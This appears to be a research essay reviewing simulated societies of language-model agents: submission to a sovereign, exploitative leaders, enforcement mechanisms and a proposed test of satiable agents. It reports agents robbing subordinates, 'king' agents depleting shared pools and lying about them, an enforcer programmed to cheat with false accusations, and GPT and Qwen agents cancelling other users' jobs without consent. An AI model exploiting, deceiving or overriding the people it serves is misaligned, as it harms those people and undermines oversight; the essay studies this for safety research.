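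Soldiers' refusal to obey orders is most likely to work as a safeguard in a mixed force of humans and AI, where a body other than the ruler controls the AI's training and enough humans remain to refuse as well. Such a force could stop an unlawful raid on the servers of an AI agent with limited goals, but not a seizure that the law permits.

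## Simulated societies in which AI agents submit to a sovereign

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the first detailed test of how language-model agents in a simulated world respond to a protector. The agents could defend themselves or submit to a stronger agent, which is the choice Hobbes described. In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under one ruler.

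### Nine agents and a permanent contract

The standard society had nine agents, each run by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each agent began with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Its prompt gave it random scores for aggressiveness, strength and covetousness (wanting more than it needs), and it remembered the last 30 events it had taken part in. Once a day it could farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or donate, though none ever donated.

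An agent targeted for robbery could resist or concede. If it resisted, its chance of winning depended on the two agents' relative strength. If it conceded, it permanently became the robber's subordinate. The robber, as its superior, had a duty to protect it from other robbers but could take any amount of its food or land. If the superior later conceded to another agent, all its subordinates also came under that agent.

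In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in most detail, robbery made up more than 60% of actions at first, and all the agents had submitted to one sovereign by day 21. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39% of actions before there was a sovereign to 4% afterward. Robberies that the victim resisted fell from 31% to 1%. Farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade offers from 13% to 23%, although agents accepted a slightly smaller share of offers.

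The rules explain much of this. An agent that concedes to another cannot later leave or rebel, and its own subjects also come under the new superior, so the number of independent agents can only fall. Eight concessions are enough to unite nine agents. The prompts also instruct subordinates not to act against their superior and to deal only with members of their own group. Some of the fall in robbery therefore follows from the rules, regardless of what the agents think of their ruler.

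The sovereign didn't need to be much stronger than its subjects. With the spread of strength that Dai and colleagues used, the strongest of nine agents would typically beat the weakest in only about 64% of fights.

Memory had the clearest effect on how fast the agents united. Agents that remembered only the latest events took more than 90 days on average, and sometimes didn't unite at all. Erasing an agent's memory whenever it became a superior or a subordinate delayed the sovereign's emergence from day 21 to day 36. Both results fit the idea that agents submit because they remember losing.

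Dai and colleagues also varied how predictable the agents were, as a rough stand-in for rationality. When they restricted the model to its most likely responses, the agents only robbed and resisted, and submitted late or never. At the loosest setting, some agents chose actions that didn't exist, such as "party". Varying predictability is a poor test of intelligence, which would require comparing weaker and stronger models. Societies of 5, 9 and 15 agents behaved similarly, and the agents' scores for aggressiveness and covetousness made little difference.

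Dai and colleagues don't report how much the sovereign took from its subjects, but their figures allow a rough guess at how often it robbed them. After unification, unresisted robberies made up about 2.7% of all actions. The sovereign was one of nine agents, so it accounted for about 11% of all actions. If it committed all of these robberies, it robbed a subject about one day in four.

The experiment also couldn't measure whether subjects stopped investing in strength, because each agent's strength was fixed. It therefore leaves open whether agents stop building up their defenses once they are protected.

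Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, had tried a similar idea with simpler agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Such agents often fail to cooperate when cheating brings more reward in the short run. Long's agents did cooperate in his "Civilization Game" once they could take account of each other's learning and vote by majority to install a sovereign, which changed the rewards for their actions.

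### Leaders that keep most of the gain

Two experiments from 2026 give a better idea of what AI rulers take. In both, the ruler has power over others but doesn't protect them from anyone.

In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) let 30 agents run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna form groups to share a fixed cost. An agent on its own pays 1 unit a round, while a group splits that 1 unit among its members. Each member except the leader also loses 0.6 a round from giving up control. The leader can take a further 0.4 a round from any member, but a victim leaves at the next opportunity, which comes every five rounds.

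In a group of ten, a member that the leader does not exploit is 0.3 better off each round than it would be alone, while an exploited member is 0.1 worse off. If the exploited member leaves, the leader's share of the cost rises by only about 0.01, compared with 0.17 in a group of three. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that the threat of leaving should restrain leaders of groups with up to seven members, as long as nobody replaces those who leave.

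In the simulations, leaders could replace followers who left. Leaders captured 92% of the total gain from cooperation when all the agents began independently. When everyone began under a single leader, leaders captured 104%, so their followers were worse off than they would have been alone. Even in groups of three to seven, Luna began exploiting someone in 21% of decisions. The larger GPT-6 Sol did so in 31% of the same decisions, and in its explanations it gave more weight to the prospect of replacing members who left. An agent that can switch protectors may therefore have little influence over its current one if other clients are waiting to join.

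*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests eleven models in groups of four that draw on a shared pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds. In one version, a "king" moves last and may take everything that remains.

If the three others take $15 each, $75 remains. A king who takes all of it earns 25 points and ends the game. If he takes only $15, he earns 20 points, including his share of what stays in the pool. The pool then recovers fully, so he can earn the same again in every later round. Restraint therefore earns him more over time, which is Olson's argument about the stationary bandit.

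Most of the models took too much anyway. Compared with groups of equals, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds fell by 73% on average under a king, and by 87% if the king could also lie about the pool's size. As kings, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash preserved the pool in every run unless they could lie. When Borah asked six of the models directly whether to grab everything or hold back, they chose correctly at least 92% of the time. An AI ruler may therefore ruin its subjects against its own interest, even if it can identify the better choice when asked. Several of these models are old, and newer ones may do better.

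### Courts, penalties and prevention

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared ways of enforcing honest trade. Eighteen agents run by DeepSeek-V3 had to barter for goods they needed, and either side of a trade could take the other's goods without delivering its own. During the 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added 16 agents programmed to cheat. The table gives the honest agents' average total utility over all rounds for six of the eight arrangements.

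| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 added cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| No enforcement | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Court that hears complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Private punishment at one's own expense | 189 | 160 | 685 |

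The mediator did best because neither side could cheat once both had handed the trade over to it. The court charged victims a fee and could fine them if their complaint failed, which discouraged complaints. But the market with a court was already well behind in the first 50 rounds, so the court's failure to stop the added cheats can't be the main reason for that market's low score. With contracts available, agents made less than a quarter as many trades as they did with no enforcement.

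Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so more runs could change the ranking. Still, the results are a warning for proposals to protect AI agents through private law rights, since agents may gain little from a right to contract or sue if using it is slow or risky. The experiment couldn't show whether protection reduces hoarding, because a fifth of all stored goods spoiled each round.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, also found prevention more effective than punishment. They put ten agents run by xAI's Grok in a simulated town where agents could punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. When software blocked these actions before they took effect, there were no crimes. When the town instead punished crimes that agents reported, the worst offender typically committed another within an hour of game time. Offenders also attacked the agents who had reported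 them.

Penalties may still deter AI agents despite this result. The worst offender, Anchor, was instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated being reported as more conflict. The penalty may also have been too small. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an offender gained 80 points from an act of intimidation and lost 210 from a proven report, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even with certain proof, they would have had to report more than 38% for intimidation to lose points on average. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when proof was certain, 11 compared with 28. In an earlier experiment, *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime fell when agents expected harsher punishment, according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues' summary.

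In the last study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the agents belonged to three organizations, one of which enforced the rules and kept the only log. There were no crimes when this enforcer was honest. When the researchers programmed it to cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 of its false accusations. The victims hardly ever tried to retaliate, and nobody proposed expelling the cheating organization's agents. An observer who counted only acts of resistance could have mistaken this enforcer for an honest one. However, the enforcer would have blocked any retaliation, so the victims' restraint may not mean that they trusted it.

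The cheating failed when the other organizations also had to approve each action and confirm each accusation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the shared record that makes this possible, so they have an interest in the result. The agents also could not attack the record, which a capable AI might do.

Agents may not set up an enforcer when they have the choice. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents without an enforcer could attack or do nothing, and early war was common even when they could talk to each other. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let groups of seven choose between a community whose members could punish each other and one without punishment. GPT-4o chose punishment 98% of the time, but o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, chose it 28%. Reasoning can't fully explain the difference, because one version of o3-mini,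 another reasoning model, always chose punishment. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery readily drafted laws to expel members but almost never passed them.

### One agent for everyone

Users could avoid conflict between their agents by sharing a single one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a shared agent with teams in which each user has a separate agent. In its 77 scenarios, users compete for something scarce, such as clinic appointments or computing time.

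The shared agent did better than teams of agents in all four kinds of task. When 4 to 16 researchers had to divide an overnight computing budget, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a shared agent and 30% as a team whose members could send messages. Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 32% and 12%, respectively. In larger teams, many agents never acted.

GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The group usually did better in runs with this interference than in runs of the same scenario without it. An arrangement can therefore look successful by total output even when agents override each other's property rights.

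Paliskara and colleagues then gave the teams a leader with no jobs of its own. Results improved both when only the leader could change jobs and when it could only give advice. Much of the benefit seems to come from having someone set priorities, which doesn't require force. But the leader and the shared agent had nothing to gain by taking resources for themselves, unlike Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' leaders. The experiment shows that central coordination can be efficient, but it doesn't test whether a powerful coordinator would stay honest.

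### Prompted rulers and remembered books

The agents in *Artificial Leviathan* may have been imitating Hobbes's account. GPT-3.5 almost certainly learned about Hobbes from its training text, and its prompts used his word "commonwealth". The prompts also stated that glory mattered more than self-preservation and that conceding made sense only after many defeats, and they instructed agents to rob when they ran short of food. Similar behavior under neutral wording would be better evidence that agents submit because they want protection.

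All these societies are small, and chance affects them a lot. The cheating enforcer in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' study let through 4 crimes in one run and 32 in another with identical rules.

None of these experiments gives an agent a goal it can fully meet and then measures how much more it gathers to defend itself, which is their most serious gap for this question. Most of the agents gain from having more or are prompted to want more, so the results provide little evidence about agents with limited goals.

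### An experiment with satiable agents

A direct test would give agents scores instead of personalities. Each agent would start with 10 units and could seize more from others. A satiable agent would get full marks for ending with at least 10 units, while an expansionist agent's score would equal its final holdings.

We can make predictions from the earlier example of an agent that needs 10 units. If the attacker, the loyal enforcer and the risk for each seized unit stay the same, and seized units also serve as defense, agents that maximize their expected scores should seize the following amounts.

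| Situation | Satiable agent | Expansionist agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 0 | About 90 |
| Attacker, no enforcer | 36 | About 107 |
| Attacker and loyal enforcer | 0 | About 90 |

The first row is an essential control. If a satiable agent seizes 36 units even when nobody can attack it, fear of robbery isn't the reason, and an enforcer probably won't help. The agent may have misunderstood its score or learned in training that more is always better.

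The experiment should also distinguish agents that disarm because they are safe from those that disarm because resistance is futile. Researchers could program a strong enforcer and a weak one that are equally likely to turn on their clients. In the earlier example, only the weak enforcer gave clients a reason to arm. Asking agents to estimate how much danger they are in would show whether those that disarm under the strong enforcer know the risk.

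Other versions of the proposed test could exclude the satiable agent from protection, or announce in advance that protection will end. *PAVE* (2026) simulates what happens after enforcement stops, but its design assumes that some deterrence remains. In the proposed test, the agents would decide whether to start arming before protection ends.

Finally, a language model should play the enforcer and set its own tribute, scored on a satiable goal in some runs and an expansionist goal in others. Researchers could then let the clients grow stronger and record whether even a satiable enforcer keeps expanding to stay ahead of them.

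Such an experiment would need many more runs than most of those above, which used five or fewer per setting. In the example, unarmed clients have a 95% chance of staying safe under a strong, loyal enforcer and an 85.5% chance under an equally strong one that turns on them one time in ten. Researchers would need about 150 runs with each enforcer to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Small models would make this affordable, but the difference between Luna and Sol suggests that larger models might behave differently as enforcers.
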